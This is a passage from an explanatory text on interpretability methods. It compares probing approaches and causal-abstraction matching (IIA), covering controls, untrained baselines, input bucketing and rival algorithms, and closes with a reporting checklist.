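Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes and argued that researchers should always use the most accurate one. On their view, probing estimates how much information the activations *R* hold about a property *T*:

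*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's mistakes make the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so a better probe gives a better estimate. For English parts of speech, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits, and their probe on BERT left 0.23.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that this argument, taken to its conclusion, makes probing pointless. If BERT produces different vectors for every sentence, we could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. The vectors then hold as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. In their experiments, BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than a fixed vector for each word in only five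 of 11 languages, and the gain was always below 9%. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but did not define "easily".

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeping only the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the resulting frontier gives each representation a single score. The area is finite only if complexity has an upper limit, so the researcher has to choose one.

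Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure a probe's accuracy and complexity together by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count includes the bits that describe the probe. For example, sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 1,000 bits. A probe that takes 200 bits to describe and needs 100 bits of corrections reduces the total to 300. A probe that memorises all the labels takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it doesn't reduce the total. The total depends on the code we choose for describing probes.

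### From probes to swaps

Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks to interventions in *CausalGym* (2024), as Sutter and colleagues note. No map can change the network's answers on ordinary inputs, so a control algorithm should keep those answers and randomise only its predictions for swaps between different inputs. In the lookup table for four inputs, that means keeping the four bold entries and randomising the other 12. If a map fits the random entries as well as the real ones, its IIA is no evidence for the algorithm.

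The carry experiment included a similar control that changed the answer by numbers other than 10. Based on the control's scores, the selectivity of the match for 10 is at most 3.4 points.

Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most accurate probe because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the activations. This advice doesn't carry over to maps, because if Sutter and colleagues' assumptions hold, a better map comes closer to a 100% match with every algorithm that solves the task. Both results rely on the assumption that different inputs produce different activations.

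Plotting the best IIA at each level of map complexity is more useful than reporting only the most flexible map's score. For Pythia, that score hardly changed during training, but the plot would show that the simplest map to reach a perfect IIA became simpler.

A simple map can still produce a false match. The maps that produced parasite features differed from rotations only in their effect on two coordinates, so on a frontier they would look like excellent matches. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of complexity, as the formula *a* × *b* showed.

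### Untrained networks as a baseline

We could instead run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and reject any family of maps that succeeds on that copy. For Pythia, this rule would reject the eight-layer reversible networks and keep rotations.

If a map scores much higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, training must have produced something the map relies on, but not necessarily the algorithm. Training may have made the inputs easier to tell apart, or made later layers respond more predictably to changes. For example, the false match between gender and verb number would pass this test, because it needs two directions that an untrained network is unlikely to have in a usable form.

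The gap between trained and untrained models also depends on the test inputs. For Pythia, it appeared only on unfamiliar names. The baseline and the main result should therefore use the same test, and it should be the hardest one available.

Randomising only one part of a network tests whether an effect depends on what that part learned. Makelov and colleagues randomised one MLP in GPT-2 Small and still found a direction with a strong effect, which showed that the effect didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. Randomising the whole network wouldn't have shown this, because the later layers couldn't have done the task either.

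### Finding the inputs on which a match holds

An average score can hide the fact that a match holds for some inputs and fails for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which the match holds. They start with a map from any search method, such as DAS, and keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. They link two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

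In their first test, they trained GPT-2 Small to compute

(*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃,

where each *o* is a comparison between two items in the prompt. The model was 99.7% accurate. They deliberately started with a causal model that was too simple, with the final answer as its only variable. At one early site, DAS found a subspace for "the answer" with an IIA of about 0.78. The largest group consisted mostly of inputs where *o*₁ and *o*₂ were not both true, so that the answer was simply *o*₃. This suggests that the subspace held *o*₃ and not the answer.

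We can check this explanation with a calculation. If the subspace holds only *o*₃, a swap fails when the source's *o*₃ is false and exactly one of the two inputs has both *o*₁ and *o*₂ true. Each comparison is true half the time, so this happens in about ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 19% of swaps. The IIA should then be about 0.81, which is close to the reported value.

Li and colleagues added a variable for "*o*₁ and *o*₂" and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into its two parts. This recovered the whole formula and ruled out the alternative "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)", which always gives the same answer.

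In their second test, they gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked it questions such as "Who filled a cup?" In the causal model, Gemma finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The match held mainly for the first three statements and the last one, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found by hand. IIA was 90% among new inputs that a classifier selected by position alone, and 98% when the classifier used sparse-autoencoder features.

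The third test was about the languages spoken in different cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version of DAS designed to change a city's language without changing other facts had an IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% within each group. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a swap with no effect would also score well. They therefore treat the groups as evidence that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The same problem affects inputs in the first test where *o*₁ and *o*₂ are both true, because the answer is then always true.

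Bucketing needs a causal model and a map to start from, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on models with a single variable. Bucketing also can't detect a false match that works on every input, because such a match would appear as one large, well-connected group.

### Letting theory set the limits

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using a theory from outside the network to limit the maps in advance. For language models, they would allow only subspaces consistent with rules described by linguists. In one of their Turkish examples, an *n* before a *g* becomes *ŋ*, the sound at the end of "sing". So *sen* + *ge* becomes *seŋge*, while *sen* + *de* stays *sende*. If a subspace holds this rule, switching it off should produce *senge*, and switching it on in the wrong place should produce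 *seŋde*. A network that had only memorised the correct forms would be unlikely to produce either.

Basing the causal model on existing theory makes a hypothesis easier to refute, but it limits the causal model more than the map. Linguistic theory, for example, doesn't specify whether a network stores a rule along a line, on a curve or at a smaller scale. Networks may also use different variables from the ones people would choose, as the Othello network did when it stored "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The carry is part of the addition method taught in schools, yet the linear map that seemed to find it in Llama was probably a false match.

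In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead restrict the network's wiring, assuming that low-level variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. With 1,000 neurons and 10 factors, we can describe the wiring with 20,000 yes-or-no entries, which record the neurons that feed each factor and the neurons it feeds. Listing every possible pair of neurons would take a million. They prove that the factors form a causal abstraction. We can also identify the factors, up to simple relabelling, if each has some neurons that connect to it alone. This condition is hard to meet in networks where most neurons respond to several concepts.

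### Several algorithms for one network

Even with an agreed family of maps, more than one algorithm can fit. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. Suppose three neurons hold the bits *a*, *b* and *c* directly, so no rotation is needed, and the network outputs whether an odd number of them are 1. One algorithm combines *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*, while another combines *b* and *c* first and then adds *a*. Replacing the values of the *a* and *b* neurons with their values from another input always gives the output the first algorithm predicts, and doing the same with the *b* and *c* neurons always gives the output the second predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, although the network combines all three bits in one step.

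We can tell the rival algorithms apart if the network discards information. Suppose the next layer keeps only *c* and whether *a* and *b* differ. To test the algorithm that combines *b* and *c*, we have to keep the base input's *a*, but that layer no longer holds it, so no swap there can do better than 50%, however flexible the map. Testing rival algorithms at several layers can therefore reveal the order of a computation, but only if the network discards information along the way.

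Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study exact matches in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such match only if it consists of invertible changes within each block, followed by a reordering with a record of which coordinates belong together.

Mixing two blocks can break a match. Suppose bits *x*₁ and *x*₂ each represent one variable, and we replace *x*₁ with *y*₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. To set *x*₁ to 1, we now have to set *y*₁ to 1 when *x*₂ is 0 and to 0 when *x*₂ is 1, so no single value of *y*₁ works in both cases. Computing *x*₁ also requires both *y*₁ and *x*₂.

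This suggests that it is better to judge a map's flexibility by how it mixes coordinates from different blocks, since changes within a block are harmless, as they are with linear maps. This kind of mixing produced the false match between gender and verb number, because the map added one to the other. But mixing isn't always harmful. Zaghw and colleagues give a four-bit example in which it leaves one particular match intact.

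The theorem assumes an exact match, so it can't show whether a match is genuine. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with autoencoders trained on artificial data. They edited one concept in a reference model and transferred the edit to four other models. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. They excluded another six models that had reconstructed the data too poorly.

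### What to report with an IIA

An IIA is easier to interpret if researchers also report:

- The score with no swap, to catch a test in which the predicted answer is usually the one that the network already gives.
- The score for a control algorithm with random predictions for swaps, to catch a map that can fit almost anything.
- The score on an untrained copy of the network, and on a copy in which only the tested part is random, to catch a map that computes the variable itself or a variable that the tested part doesn't hold.
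- The scores for several families of maps, to catch a result that depends on the map's flexibility.
- The score on new names, words or formats, to catch memorisation.
- The score for a rival algorithm that solves the same task, to catch a test that can't distinguish the two.
- Separate scores for different kinds of input, to catch a causal model that is right only some of the time.
- The effect of deleting the swapped subspace, and a map of the outputs across it, to catch parasite features.
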